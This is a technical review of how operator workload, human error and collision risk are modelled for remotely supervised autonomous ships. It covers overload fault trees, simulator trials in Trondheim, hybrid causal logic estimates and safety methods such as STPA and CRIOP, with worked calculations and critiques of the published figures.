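The intermediate level exceeds the limit by only 2.2 points, and the ratings for the conversation are based on full sentences. If one or two words were enough, listening would score 3 and speaking 2. The total would then fall to 22.2, which is not an overload. The result can therefore depend on one judgement by the analyst about how people talk on the radio.

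The sum also treats the activities as simultaneous. An operator will usually read the data, then judge the proposal, then make the call. If the operator follows this order strictly, the three steps score 10.4, 6.8 and 10. Continued monitoring of the other ships adds 7.6, which brings the peak to 18. The high level has the same peak if the operator performs its tasks one at a time, so the load never reaches 25 at either level.

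Operators overlap some of these tasks, especially when they are in a hurry, so the true load probably lies between the two calculated values. An analyst could use the plans in a CoTA to add only the ratings of tasks that overlap, but Liu and Che add the ratings of all the tasks.

### The overload gate

Overload can make several errors more likely at the same time, which breaks the ordinary fault tree's assumption that basic events are independent. Liu and Che model this with a new gate. Its inputs are the operator's tasks at the current level of control. If their ratings total more than 25, overload occurs and raises the probabilities of the operator's errors in one of two ways:

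- **The operator attempts everything but does it less well.** This leads to errors of commission, in which a person performs a task wrongly, for example by misreading a distance.
- **The operator drops some tasks.** This leads to errors of omission, such as not calling the vessel traffic service.

Liu and Che assume that 80% of operators attempt every task when overload is intermediate, but only 20% do when it is high, because a person with far too much to do eventually has to drop some tasks.

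For errors of commission, their published probabilities correspond to the formula

p × e^(0.2 × (W − 25)),

where p is the normal probability of the error and W is the total demand. The multiplier is about 1.6 at the intermediate level and 28 at the high level. An operator who normally misjudges a situation 1% of the time would do so about 28% of the time when attempting everything at the high level. Since only one operator in five does this, the overall probability comes to 6.3%.

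For errors of omission, Liu and Che rank the tasks and assume that the operator is most likely to skip the lowest-ranked one. At the intermediate level, this task is checking the assessment with someone else, and the probability of skipping it rises from 0.01% to 18%. At the high level, the operator cannot skip switching to manual control, planning or giving commands, because nobody would then be steering the ship. The operator is most likely to skip the calls to check the situation, with a probability of 72%.

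The gates also connect the levels. An overloaded operator is more likely to misread a good proposal and take over unnecessarily, which increases the load further. This effect is small in the model. The share of proposals the operator does not follow rises from 11.1% to 11.6%, and in most of these cases the ship's proposal was wrong.

The approach comes from aviation. Che, Zeng and colleagues designed an earlier overload gate in *A fault tree-based approach for aviation risk analysis considering mental workload overload* and used it to analyse a helicopter crash in Maryland.

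### Collision probability with and without overload

Liu and Che calculate the following probabilities for the crossing encounter.

| Situation | Without overload | With overload |
|---|---|---|
| The ship proposes a manoeuvre (93% of encounters) | 1.03% | 4.19% |
| The ship finds no solution (7%) | 1.84% | 15.43% |
| All encounters | 1.06% | 4.98% |

Overload makes a collision more than four times as likely. The 1.06% seems slightly wrong, since the two figures above it combine to 1.09%, but the difference hardly changes the comparison. "Collision" here means that the autonomous ship fails to avoid the other vessel, whose crew might still avoid contact.

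Most of the added risk comes after the operator takes over. When the ship has proposed a manoeuvre, the probability that the operator follows an unsafe one rises from 0.03% to 0.66%, while the probability of an unsafe manoeuvre under manual control rises from 0.46% to 3.5%. The probability of not detecting the other vessel stays at 0.07%, because Liu and Che assume the operator is not overloaded while monitoring.

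Birnbaum importance measures how critical an event is. It is the difference between the probability of a collision if the event is certain to happen and the probability if it cannot happen. Loss of control, limited manoeuvrability, and failures of the propulsion or steering gear score highest, at 0.99 without overload and 0.96 with it, because no decision by the operator can make up for them. If the ship has no proposal, late or wrong commands from the operator are just as critical.

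Operator overload most changes the importance of the ship's failure to collect correct data. When the ship has proposed a manoeuvre, the importance of this failure rises from 0.14 under a normal load to 0.79 under overload. This means that an operator with a normal load usually prevents a collision after such a failure, but an overloaded operator usually does not.

The likely reason is the shared dependence on the ship's data, which leaves a call to someone else as the only independent check. The published numbers fit this explanation. The ship's data collection fails with probability 0.0316, and the call fails to expose the error with probability 0.0101. Together they give

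0.0316 × 0.0101 ≈ 0.0003,

which is nearly the whole 0.03% risk of following an unsafe proposal. Under overload, operators often skip the call, so its failure probability rises to 0.192 and the product to 0.006.

### What an overloaded operator should drop

Liu and Che recommend that overloaded operators drop some tasks, in a set order, instead of attempting all of them badly. When assessing a proposal, the operator should first drop part of the data collection, then the assessment, and finally the call. When steering, the operator should first stop confirming the planned path with the vessel traffic service, then drop part of the data collection, and finally drop the calls to check the situation. In the model, dropping tasks in this order reduces the collision probability from 4.98% to 2.87%.

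Telling an overloaded operator to stop thinking about a manoeuvre before giving up a phone call makes sense if the call brings in independent information, for example from a traffic centre with its own radar, but much less sense if the call is to a colleague looking at the same screen. An operator who has not studied the situation may also struggle to ask a useful question. A separate radar feed, or a second person to make the call, would give the same protection without requiring the operator to remember an unusual order of priorities.

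The case for dropping tasks depends heavily on the value of 0.2 that Liu and Che assumed in the formula. They tested values from 0.1 to 0.3 and found that the collision probability rises exponentially across this range. At 0.1, the multiplier at the high level is about 5 instead of 28, so attempting every task would do far less harm. At 0.3, it is about 146, which would raise a 1% error probability above 100%. The formula therefore cannot hold for every combination of load and error that the model covers.

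### Where the numbers come from

Liu and Che take the limit of 25 from *Workload Profiles* (Rusnock and Borghetti, 2018), which they describe as applying VACP to remotely piloted aircraft. *Workload Profiles* presents a way to estimate workload continuously and plot it over time, but Liu and Che compare the limit with a single total for a whole stage of the encounter. A limit for the load at one moment may not suit such a total, and nobody appears to have tested the limit with ship operators.

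The normal probabilities for errors of commission come from CREAM, a general method for estimating human error that Hollnagel published in 1998. Liu and Che assumed a probability of 0.0001 for each error of omission and also assumed how operators split between attempting everything and dropping tasks. They adapted the exponential curve from a study of a digital co-pilot for small aircraft. The ship's failure rates come from other risk studies. None of the operator error probabilities comes from observations in a shore control centre.

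The journal *Engineering Intelligence and Innovation* put Liu and Che's article online on 5 April 2026, in its first issue. The PDF still has template placeholders for the dates and DOI. No later version appears to exist.

The article also has some inconsistencies. It gives the probability that the ship fails to raise an alert as 0.0316 in the text but 0.00001 in a table. At the high level, it ranks collecting data above confirming the path, yet gives the operator a 7% chance of dropping the data collection and only a 0.7% chance of dropping the confirmation. Anyone reusing the numbers should recalculate them. The fourfold increase is best read as illustrating how much overload could matter.

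### The simulator trials in Trondheim

Cheng and colleagues used a simulator to look for the errors they had derived from a ferry operator's CoTA tasks. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports on the same experiment, so neither paper is independent confirmation of the other.

The 32 participants were 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly played video games. They supervised simulated copies of *milliAmpere2*, a small research ferry that crosses a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. In the critical scenario, the ferry stopped to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of a second boat. The software could not handle two boats at once, so the participant had to press a button to take control and then steer with a joystick. According to Veitch and colleagues, each participant intervened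 twice, once after the automation detected the problem and handed over control, and once when the participant had to detect it.

The researchers varied five conditions:

- **Experience:** navigator or gamer.
- **Waiting time before the event:** 5 or 30 minutes.
- **Task complexity:** one ferry with fewer than ten boats nearby, or three ferries with fifteen boats.
- **Available time:** 20 or 60 seconds before the collision.
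- **Warning:** given or not given.

Errors were measured using simulator data and interviews. The simulator recorded how long the participant took to press the button, how far the ferry was from both boats at that moment, and how close it came to them afterwards. A distance counted as safe if it exceeded the combined length of the two vessels, about 15 metres. In interviews, participants said whether they had noticed the danger and whether they had a strategy. The share of takeovers that came in time was as follows:

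| Condition | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, one ferry | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds, three ferries | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds, one or three ferries | 100% | 100% |

Available time had the strongest effect on takeover time (p < 0.0001), followed by the warning (p = 0.007) and task complexity (p = 0.035). Experience and waiting time had no significant effect on it.

Cheng and colleagues put their results into a Bayesian network, in which a takeover is adequate only if it happens in time and the ferry is at a safe distance from both boats when the operator takes control. With 60 seconds available, 69% of takeovers were adequate, compared with 20% when only 20 seconds were available. Averaged over all conditions in the network, 12% of the manual steering was adequate, 75% was inadequate and 13% was a failure. The standard for steering was strict, since an adequate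 performance required a strategy as well as safe distances.

The similar results for navigators and gamers don't justify hiring gamers as ship operators. The test lasted less than a minute, used a joystick and involved small boats in a canal, so navigators had little chance to use what they know about weather, large ships or other crews' habits. The finding also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version with the same title, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that skill mattered in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, in favour of the gamers. The 2024 version reports that neither group did better.

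### Does error rise with load?

The trials support the idea that people make more errors under a heavier load. Averaged over the other conditions, takeovers came too late in 6% of cases with one ferry and 31% with three. But the trials tested only two levels of load, so they cannot show whether errors rise steadily or jump past some threshold. Cheng and colleagues also did not score the demand with VACP, so their results cannot show where a limit such as 25 should lie.

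Liu and Che's score stays the same whether the operator has one minute or twenty, but available time was the most important factor in the simulator trials. When operators had 60 seconds, supervising three ferries caused no late takeovers. A more realistic model would include how much work the operator has to fit into each minute. If the tasks take 8 minutes, an operator with 20 minutes is busy 40% of the time, while an operator with 8 minutes has no time for any interruption.

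They also disagree about when overload begins. Liu and Che assume that it starts only after the operator has detected the other vessel. In the simulator, participants did worst while they were still monitoring, with three ferries to watch and no warning. The model may therefore underestimate the risk that a busy operator never notices the danger.

These times cannot be applied directly to a large ship. A cargo ship's operator has more time than a canal ferry's, but the ship also takes longer to turn. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) summarises a survey about conventional merchant ships, in which respondents estimated that it takes several minutes to respond and understand the situation, including the walk to the controls. They estimated that the time available in hazardous situations is also several minutes, but their answers varied widely.

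Veitch (2023) published the raw data from the Trondheim experiment, so other researchers can fit different curves to the reaction times. A proper test of Liu and Che's model would need at least three levels of load, a separate measurement of workload and a count of each type of error. Researchers can measure workload during the task. For example, *Towards advanced decision making support for shipping safety* describes experiments that used near-infrared light to record brain activity during ship collision avoidance, with one group under low workload and one under high. Measurements like this could show the load at which performance starts to fall.

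### How many ships one operator can supervise

Liu and Che assume six ships per operator, as did the earlier studies by Ramos and colleagues. An operator who divided attention equally would have ten minutes an hour for each ship. If each check lasted one minute, each ship would go unwatched for five minutes between checks.

A planner cannot use the VACP total to judge whether six ships are too many, because monitoring scores the same for one ship as for six, and the intermediate and high levels include only the ship in trouble. The trials in Trondheim compared one ferry with three, but the researchers also changed the traffic, so the effect of the extra ferries alone is unknown.

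How often the ships need help may matter more than how many there are. Suppose each ship calls for help once every 10 hours on average, and each call keeps the operator busy for 15 minutes. With six ships, the other five make an average of 5 × 0.25 ÷ 10 = 0.125 calls during that time. The chance that at least one of them calls is

1 − e^(−0.125) ≈ 12%.

With three ships, the risk is about 5%. Halving the number of calls per ship would reduce the risk for six ships to about 6%, nearly as much as removing three ships would.

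This calculation assumes that the calls are independent, but fog, heavy traffic or a satellite navigation failure could affect several ships in the same area at once and leave the operator with a queue of alarms. A control centre could reduce this risk by giving each operator ships in different places, or by having a colleague ready to take over some of the ships. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* finds that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Planners should therefore base staffing on the busiest few minutes they can reasonably expect rather than an average hour.

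Another approach is to make the ship less dependent on the operator responding quickly. *Foundation models on the bridge* proposes software that interprets camera images and selects one cautious manoeuvre for the ship to follow until the operator responds to an alert. The operator can override it immediately. This is meant to let one person supervise several vessels, although the researchers evaluated it with only one vessel.

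### When there is too little to do

Liu and Che's model includes the effects of too much workload but not of too little. An operator who has watched six uneventful ships for five hours has the same 0.45% probability of missing an alert as one who has just started. The model includes errors that boredom could easily cause, such as checking a ship too rarely, but their probabilities do not change with time on watch.

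The simulator evidence on boredom is weak and somewhat contradictory. Veitch and colleagues found that longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. In their earlier 2023 version, they reported an effect on performance when time was short. Cheng and colleagues found that waiting time significantly affected how close the ferry was to the boats at takeover and how well participants steered afterwards.

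The steering figures do not show that the longer wait did harm. After taking over, participants who had waited 30 minutes kept a safe distance from both boats more often than those who had waited 5 minutes. The shares were 50% and 0% with 20 seconds available, and 33% and 25% with 60 seconds. These figures exclude trials in which the ferry collided before the participant took over.

The experiment also tested attention only mildly. Half an hour is much shorter than the uneventful eight-hour shifts that operators of uncrewed aircraft often work. The researchers told participants to keep watching the screens, and they left out of the analysis failures to monitor regularly and to notice an alarm, the errors most likely to occur when an operator's mind wanders. An operator on a quiet night watch may behave very differently from a volunteer who expects something to happen.

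Cheng and colleagues suggest keeping bored operators alert with suitable side activities, based on research with drivers of automated cars. Giving operators more ships to watch would also keep them busier, but it would make simultaneous alarms more likely. A CoTA can help a designer find the parts of the voyage where side activities are needed, because the operator's tree contains only parallel monitoring tasks there. The designer could add a small task in those periods, such as confirming each ship's next change of course. If the operator did not respond, the system could alert a colleague before any ship needed help.

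## Estimating the probability of collision

A fault tree can give the probability that one event in an encounter fails. To estimate how often a ship will collide, an analyst also needs to know how many encounters it will have and how likely each course of events is. Hybrid causal logic (HCL) combines these in one model. Mosleh, one of CoTA's inventors, helped develop HCL. Analysts applied it to aviation, nuclear power and the offshore industry before ship collisions.

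### Three layers

The top layer of an HCL model is an event sequence diagram. Below it, fault trees break down events such as a loss of steering into equipment failures. The bottom layer consists of Bayesian networks, which mainly model human errors. Fault trees suit machinery because a given combination of failures always has the same result. If both power supplies fail, for example, the ship loses power. Bayesian networks suit human errors because factors such as fatigue only change how likely an error is. A tired operator will usually still notice an alarm, but is less likely to than a rested one.

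In a Bayesian network, each factor is a node with several possible states, such as "rested" and "tired", and arrows connect each factor to those it influences. Each influenced node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the factors that influence it.

The networks also let an analyst model causes that several errors share. Suppose an operator is tired on 20% of watches and misses an alert with probability 0.2 when tired and 0.02 when rested. On average, the operator misses

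0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 5.6%

of alerts. If the ship repeats an unanswered alert and the two misses are independent, the operator misses both with probability 0.056² ≈ 0.003. But an operator who was tired at the first alert is still tired at the second, so the correct figure is

0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.02² ≈ 0.008,

which is more than two and a half times as high. In an HCL model, both misses depend on the same fatigue node, so the software calculates them together.

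CoTA fits between the top two layers, where it supplies the intermediate events of the fault trees. The operator's failures at the bottom of those trees connect to the Bayesian networks. HCL does not require CoTA. *On the Use of the Hybrid Causal Logic Methodology* (2020), the first application of HCL to ship collisions, links human errors directly from the sequence diagram to Bayesian networks, without a task analysis. This is simpler for a crewed ship, where the same officers judge the danger and decide what to do. On a remotely supervised ship, software and the operator share this work, so the links in the CoTA matter more.

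### Adding up the paths

The expected number of collisions in a year is

Σ (encounters of each type per year × total probability of the paths that end in collision),

where the sum covers head-on, overtaking and crossing encounters. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its events, each one conditional on the events before it.

For illustration, take a ship that turns without waiting for approval and has 40 crossing encounters a year in which the two vessels would collide if neither acted. These are the main paths on which the ship fails to get clear:

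| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The ship misses the other vessel, and so does the operator | 0.01 × 0.7 | 0.0070 |
| The ship detects it but chooses an unsafe manoeuvre, and the operator does not intervene | 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.0020 |
| The ship detects it and chooses a safe manoeuvre, but the steering fails | 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| **Total** | | **0.0095** |

If the other vessel also fails to get clear one time in 20, the probability of a collision is 0.0095 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005 per encounter. With 40 encounters a year, that is about 0.019 collisions a year, or one every 53 years. The analyst repeats the calculation for the other two types of encounter and adds the results.

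The 0.7 in the first path is a conditional probability, for an operator who has received no alarm.

### A fish-feed carrier on the Norwegian coast

*Risk assessment using Hybrid Causal Logic (HCL) modelling*, a master's thesis, uses CoTA to estimate the collision risk of an unmanned version of the fish-feed carrier on a route from Brønnøysund south to Kristiansund.

The thesis estimates the number of encounters from vessel frequencies and data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position, course and speed by radio. Traffic data matter because the same traffic produces far more encounters of some types than others. If the carrier sails at 12 knots and all other ships sail at 10, with equal traffic in both directions, it closes on oncoming ships at 22 knots but on ships going the same way at only 2. It therefore meets 11 ships head-on for every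 one it overtakes. Only a few of these ships will be on a collision course. AIS data undercount small boats because many of them carry no transmitter.

Equipment failure rates come from the literature, IMO's event frequencies, and OREDA, a handbook of reliability data from the offshore oil and gas industry. The thesis uses OREDA's rates for critical failures, which stop equipment from doing its job.

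Three Bayesian networks model the operators, one for each IDA phase. A review of human reliability research guided their design, but the probabilities for the input nodes come from a study of how people work with autonomous underwater vehicles. Both kinds of operator supervise a machine they cannot see, but an underwater vehicle rarely has to give way to other vessels, and its operator is unlikely to be watching five others in traffic.

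The thesis found the ship very reliable and the operators likely to fail. It estimated a higher collision probability than comparable studies, although those dealt with other types of vessel in other settings. The author thinks the result for the operators is most likely due to the high uncertainty of the input values and calls for more research on human reliability.

This explanation is a good reason to distrust the operator result, but it does not show why the result was high instead of low. One possible reason is how analysts assign probabilities when they lack data. Suppose an operator errs with probability 0.001 in good conditions, 0.01 in medium ones and 0.1 in bad ones. An analyst who doesn't know how common each condition is might give each a probability of one third, for an average error probability of 3.7%. If conditions are actually good 90% of the time, medium 9% and bad 1%, the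 average is only 0.28%. The seemingly neutral even split would then give an error probability about 13 times the actual one.

The ship's good result should also be treated with caution, because OREDA covers hardware. Its failure rates leave out cases in which every sensor works but the software misjudges a fishing boat. Estimates of such errors have to come from the other sources, and data on collision avoidance software are also scarce.

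### A scale model in Nanjing

*Use of Hybrid Causal Logic Method for Preliminary Hazard Analysis* (2022) applies HCL without CoTA to an uncrewed ship with an operator ashore. The researchers describe H-SIA as suitable only for qualitative analysis, but the Norwegian thesis had already put numbers into fault trees built from a CoTA.

The model starts when an object appears on the planned route. It defines the accident as contact with that object, so it does not cover collisions between ships under way. To get data on autonomous navigation, the researchers ran trials on a lake in Wuhan and a river in Nanjing with a 1:7 scale model ship, 7.2 metres long, which could navigate by itself or under remote control. Machinery failure rates came from conventional ships and other industries.

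The ship avoided the object and carried on in 94.5% of cases. Remote control failed with a probability of only 0.0077, and the researchers named failures of perception and machinery as the main causes of contact. This is nearly the opposite of the thesis's conclusion about where the weakness lies.

The trials had a fairly small influence on the operator's estimated probability of error. The researchers started with a basic probability of 0.00858, citing an earlier model of human error and their own statistics. They then used a network of 15 factors to adjust it for the operators' performance, the ship's condition and the surroundings, which lowered it by only 10%.

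Some of the tables in that network rest on very few observations. For communication quality, the researchers assumed that the probability of each state is proportional to

e^(−R × d),

where d is the distance between that state and the states of the factors behind it, and R measures how closely communication follows those factors. To find R, they used 33 observations with good surroundings and medium bandwidth. Communication was good in 9 of them and medium in 24, which gives R = 3.55. When both factors are good, the formula then gives a 97% probability of good communication. If 12 of the 33 observations had been good instead of 9, R would have been 2.0 and the probability 87%. Three observations would have raised the chance of imperfect communication from 3% to 13%.

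The model greatly overstates how often machinery will fail when the ship has to avoid an object, because it uses the probability that propulsion fails at any time during a voyage. The ship has two independent propulsion lines, and the researchers calculate a 0.54% probability that both fail during a 30-day voyage without repairs. Spread over the voyage's 720 hours, that is about 0.0000075 per hour. An encounter lasts only minutes or hours, and a ship that had lost all propulsion earlier in the voyage would no longer be sailing towards the object.

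### A baseline for crewed ships

*On the Use of the Hybrid Causal Logic Methodology* could in principle provide figures for crewed ships to compare with those for autonomous ships. The researchers studied 50 investigation reports on collisions, most of them from 2010 to 2017. In their model, a dangerous encounter has a 0.61 probability of ending in a collision, and human error accounts for 94% of these collisions.

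All 50 reports are about ships that collided. They can show how often officers were tired before a collision, but estimating the conditional probability of a collision when an officer is tired also requires knowing how often tired officers avoided one. The researchers filled in the tables using both the reports and expert judgement.

The paper checks its model against the Singapore Strait, where the model gave 1.11 collisions a year for 1997 to 2002 and the records show 1.80. This supports the model less than it seems to. The 1.11 is the model's probability of collision in a dangerous encounter, 0.6073, multiplied by the annual number of dangerous encounters, which must have been about 1.83. That number came from counts of traffic conflicts and published "causation probabilities", such as 1 in 7,700 for crossing encounters. The paper interprets a causation probability as the chance that a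 conflict calls for avoiding action, but in most collision research it means the chance that two ships on a collision course actually collide. On the usual definition, 1.83 is already an estimate of annual collisions, very close to the recorded 1.80, and multiplying it by 0.6073 made it less accurate.

### Why the estimates cannot be ranked

The table includes Liu and Che's overload model for comparison.

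| Study | Starting point | Outcome counted | Source of human-error data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Risk assessment using Hybrid Causal Logic (HCL) modelling* | Vessel on a collision course | Collision | Study of underwater vehicles | Higher than comparable studies |
| *Use of Hybrid Causal Logic Method for Preliminary Hazard Analysis* | Object on the planned route | Contact with the object | Earlier model, scale-model trials, experts | 5.5% |
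| *On the Use of the Hybrid Causal Logic Methodology* | Crewed ships already in a dangerous encounter | Collision | Accident reports, experts | 61% |
| Liu and Che | Vessel crossing from starboard | Autonomous ship fails to get clear | General error rates, assumptions | 5.0% |

The estimates of 5% for the autonomous ship and 61% for the crewed ship do not show that the autonomous ship is 12 times safer, because the crewed-ship model begins much later, when the situation is already dangerous. For example, if a ship collides once in 10,000 encounters and one encounter in 100 becomes dangerous, its collision probability is 0.01% per encounter but 1% per dangerous encounter.

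Outcomes and waters also differ between studies. *Risk assessment of collisions of an autonomous passenger ferry* (2021) uses a Bayesian network for a ferry in a canal, where distances and speeds are very different from those on the open coast.

Some studies do not give a probability. In *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*, ten experts helped to identify possible errors, and the researchers scored each error by how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. The result is a priority score between 0 and 1, which is not the probability that the error will occur.

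A fair comparison of two ships would use the same model, traffic, starting point and outcome for both. If the analyst counts twice as many encounters as there are, both results will double, but their ratio will still be correct.

### The shortage of data on human error

Using the same model for both ships does not cancel errors in the data on human performance, because an officer on the bridge and an operator ashore do different jobs. *Review of human error assessment methods* (de Abreu, Martins and colleagues, 2023) examines five established methods for estimating error probabilities. Two came from nuclear power, three were meant for general use, and none was designed for shore control centres.

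Most of these methods start with a basic error probability for a type of task and multiply it by factors for conditions such as stress or poor training. A basic probability from one industry can be used in another if the tasks are alike. For example, finding a valve stuck in the wrong position is a similar job on a ship and in a power plant. The factors for conditions are harder to transfer. de Abreu and colleagues checked whether the methods cover four conditions that matter ashore: information overload, loss of situational awareness, skills that fade through disuse, and boredom. Only HEART, a general method from the 1980s, gives numbers relevant to all four, and it covers situational awareness only in part. The researchers consider HEART a reasonable starting point for a new maritime method.

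Gargadennec's (2023) thesis, *Human Reliability Analysis of a safety operator on an autonomous passenger ferry*, uses such multipliers to compare an operator on board *milliAmpere2*, the Trondheim research ferry, with one in a control room. It applies SPAR-H, one of the two nuclear methods, to nine possible failures, from not finding the charging cable to steering badly. The estimated probabilities of failing to manage passengers and of failing at a manual takeover at least double when the operator moves ashore. This comparison is more informative than the separate probabilities because both versions use the same ferry and tasks. However, the increase comes from the multipliers that Gargadennec chose for work in a control room, so it is a structured judgement rather than a measurement.

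de Abreu and colleagues expect no useful historical data in the near or medium term, and experts have too little experience of shore control to fill the gap reliably. They suggest collecting data in simulators. The Trondheim trials are a start, but a conditional probability table needs many observations for each combination of conditions. Three factors with three states each already give 27 combinations.

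### "At least as safe" as a crewed ship

A collision estimate can show that an autonomous ship is at least as safe as a crewed one only if it is lower than the crewed ship's figure by more than its own uncertainty.

Suppose the collision rate of crewed ships on a route is known exactly, and the best estimate for an autonomous ship is 20% lower. The analyst is 90% sure that the autonomous ship's true rate lies between a tenth of the estimate and ten times the estimate. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for failure probabilities, the probability that the autonomous ship is safer is only about 56%. If the best estimate were a tenth of the crewed rate, this probability would rise to 95%. None of the studies above gives estimates for both a crewed and an autonomous ship on the same route with uncertainty ranges this explicit.

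Showing from experience at sea that autonomous ships collide no more often than crewed ships would also take a long time. If crewed ships of a certain type collide once per 1,000 ship-years, autonomous ships would need about 3,000 ship-years without a collision to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 ships would take 30 years, and the software would probably change many times in that period.

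The collision rate also measures only part of a ship's safety. The HCL study of crewed ships stops at impact, partly because the industry had not agreed on how an unmanned ship should respond afterwards. A collision may injure fewer people on an unmanned ship, but there is no crew on board to stop a leak or pick up survivors from the other vessel.

A collision estimate can still show that a design must change, if the estimated rate exceeds that of crewed ships even with optimistic inputs for the operator. An approval authority can also use the model to identify which assumptions the safety claim depends on, and ask for evidence for them.

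### What a sensitivity analysis can show

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input at a time and observes how the result responds. These responses are often more useful than the result itself. *Combined Fault Tree Analysis and Bayesian Network for Reliability Assessment* (2026), a study of ship engines, finds that adding redundant equipment reduces failure risk by up to 43%, depending on the subsystem. A designer can use a relative figure like this even if the underlying failure rates are somewhat wrong.

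HCL models use two common measures of a component's importance. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk rises if the component is certain to fail. Fussell–Vesely importance, in the form used for crewed ships, is the share of the risk that would disappear if the component never failed. A component that almost never fails can have a high risk achievement worth but a low Fussell–Vesely importance. Such a component needs careful maintenance, but making it more reliable would reduce the risk only slightly.

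Researchers in the Nanjing study set each factor in the remote-control network to its best state. Software performance made the most difference, followed by weather, the operator's experience and traffic density. Fatigue came last of the seven factors tested. Guaranteed good weather reduced the probability of failure from 0.0077 to 0.0062. This test measures only how much improving a factor from its current state would help, so fatigue would rank low if the operators were seldom tired during the trials, however dangerous it is. The ranking also depends on weights from three experts.

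Analysts can also use a Bayesian network to work backwards, by assuming that a collision has happened and calculating which causes become more likely. *Risk assessment of maritime autonomous surface ships collisions using an FTA-FBN model* uses this method to identify physical attacks, poorly trained shore operators, insufficient maintenance and cyber threats as key risks. The study was a response to the lack of accident data, so its list is best used for deciding what to investigate.

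A sensitivity analysis is most helpful when it is tied to a decision. Suppose a ship's software fails to handle an encounter with probability 0.01, the operator then fails to rescue the situation with an unknown probability h, and a steering failure causes a collision with probability 0.0005. The collision probability is roughly

0.01 × h + 0.0005.

The designers can afford either a second alarm, which would halve h, or a backup steering system, which would halve the risk from steering.

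| Operator's failure probability (h) | Collision probability | Reduction from second alarm | Reduction from backup steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0006 | 0.00005 | 0.00025 |
| 5% | 0.0010 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| 30% | 0.0035 | 0.00150 | 0.00025 |

The collision probability varies almost sixfold, so it is too uncertain to quote as a fact about the ship. But the choice depends only on whether h is above or below 5%, and testing that in a simulator takes much less time than measuring h precisely. If operators rescued the situation in all of 59 independent, realistic trials, the designers could be 95% confident that h is below 5% and buy the backup steering.

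## Comparison with other safety methods

A collision model can only include failures that someone has already thought of. Designers of autonomous ships can look for failures with CoTA or several other methods. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an analyst searches for commands that could lead to an accident. In Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis (CRIOP), operators and specialists review a control room by working through scenarios. DNV, a company that classifies ships, developed the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) for EMSA to rate the risks of autonomous ship designs.

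| Method | What the analyst needs | Result | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTA | An event sequence diagram and a list of agents | Task trees with the dependencies between agents | Delays, and harmful actions that are nobody's task |
| STPA | A diagram of who or what controls what | Unsafe commands, their causes and safety requirements | Why a person makes a bad decision |
| CRIOP | A control room or a plan for one, checklists and experienced operators | Problems and recommendations | Software faults that no participant thinks of |
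| RBAT | A description of the voyage, its automation and its safeguards | A risk level for each failure | How often the failure happens |

The blind spots of CRIOP and RBAT are inferences from how the methods work.

### STPA and unsafe commands

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Equipment does not have to break for an accident to happen; it is enough that nobody keeps the system within safe limits. Chaal, Valdez Banda and colleagues (2020), in *A framework to model the STPA hierarchical control structure*, describe four steps:

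1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could cause them and the constraints that would prevent the hazards.
2. Draw the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming up.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action, and recommend changes.

In STPA, a command can be unsafe because it is missing, harmful, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. Checking for harmful commands fills a gap in CoTA because it requires the analyst to consider what happens if the operator takes control unnecessarily.

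The difficult step for autonomous ships has been drawing the control structure. Chaal and colleagues found that most earlier studies were based on very little information about the ships, so their results stayed general, and some studies left out the diagram. To supply the missing information, Chaal and colleagues used knowledge of conventional ships. They assumed that software would take over the crew's functions, and used seafarers' experience to describe what each function involves.

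They concluded that the seafarers' information was essential, and that fitting autonomous ships into the existing system of maritime organisations raises problems that designers need to address early. Their diagram of the ship has the shore control centre at the top, with a "virtual captain" below it that monitors the other functions. It shows no links between functions at the same level, because developers were still working on each technology separately. A hidden dependency could easily arise between such functions, for example if collision avoidance and docking use the same camera.

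STPA is also of limited use for analysing human error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, argue that it can detect problems in a task but captures less of the thinking and organisational factors behind them. They therefore combine it with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts the causes of human error into unsafe acts, the conditions that precede them, poor supervision and organisational influences. They apply the combined method to remotely controlled ships with seafarers on board and, based on the results, recommend better technology and targeted operator training.

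The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes another remedy, STPA-cog, which brings STPA closer to CoTA by adding IDAC, the crew version of the model behind CoTA's three phases.

### CRIOP and the ferry *Estelle*

Norway's offshore oil industry used the CRIOP method for its control rooms long before anyone planned a control room for autonomous ships. *Challenges and Opportunities in Remote Operations of Automated Passenger Ferries* (Park, Johnsen and colleagues, 2025) reports the method's first use for a control centre for such ships. The centre would serve MF *Estelle*, which began sailing in Stockholm in 2023 as the world's first commercial autonomous passenger ferry. The centre is meant to let fewer people manage several vessels from shore.

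At a workshop, the ferry's operator described his concerns, and the participants went through a checklist and a set of scenarios. They identified four main needs:

- A task analysis, to support a safer design of the control centre and safer operation of the ferry.
- Alarms, camera images and other tools that let the operator understand what is happening on board.
- Good communication between the control centre, passengers, the vessel traffic service and emergency centres.
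- Preparation for a fire on the ferry, a fire in the control centre and a collision in heavy traffic.

The call for a task analysis came late in the ferry's development. According to *Designing HMI for remote operation of urban autonomous ferries with CRIOP* (Park, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), the team had already designed a screen interface and installed it on board. Designing it around the user had been hard because nobody had defined the operator's role. The need for a control centre became clear only after more than a year of service.

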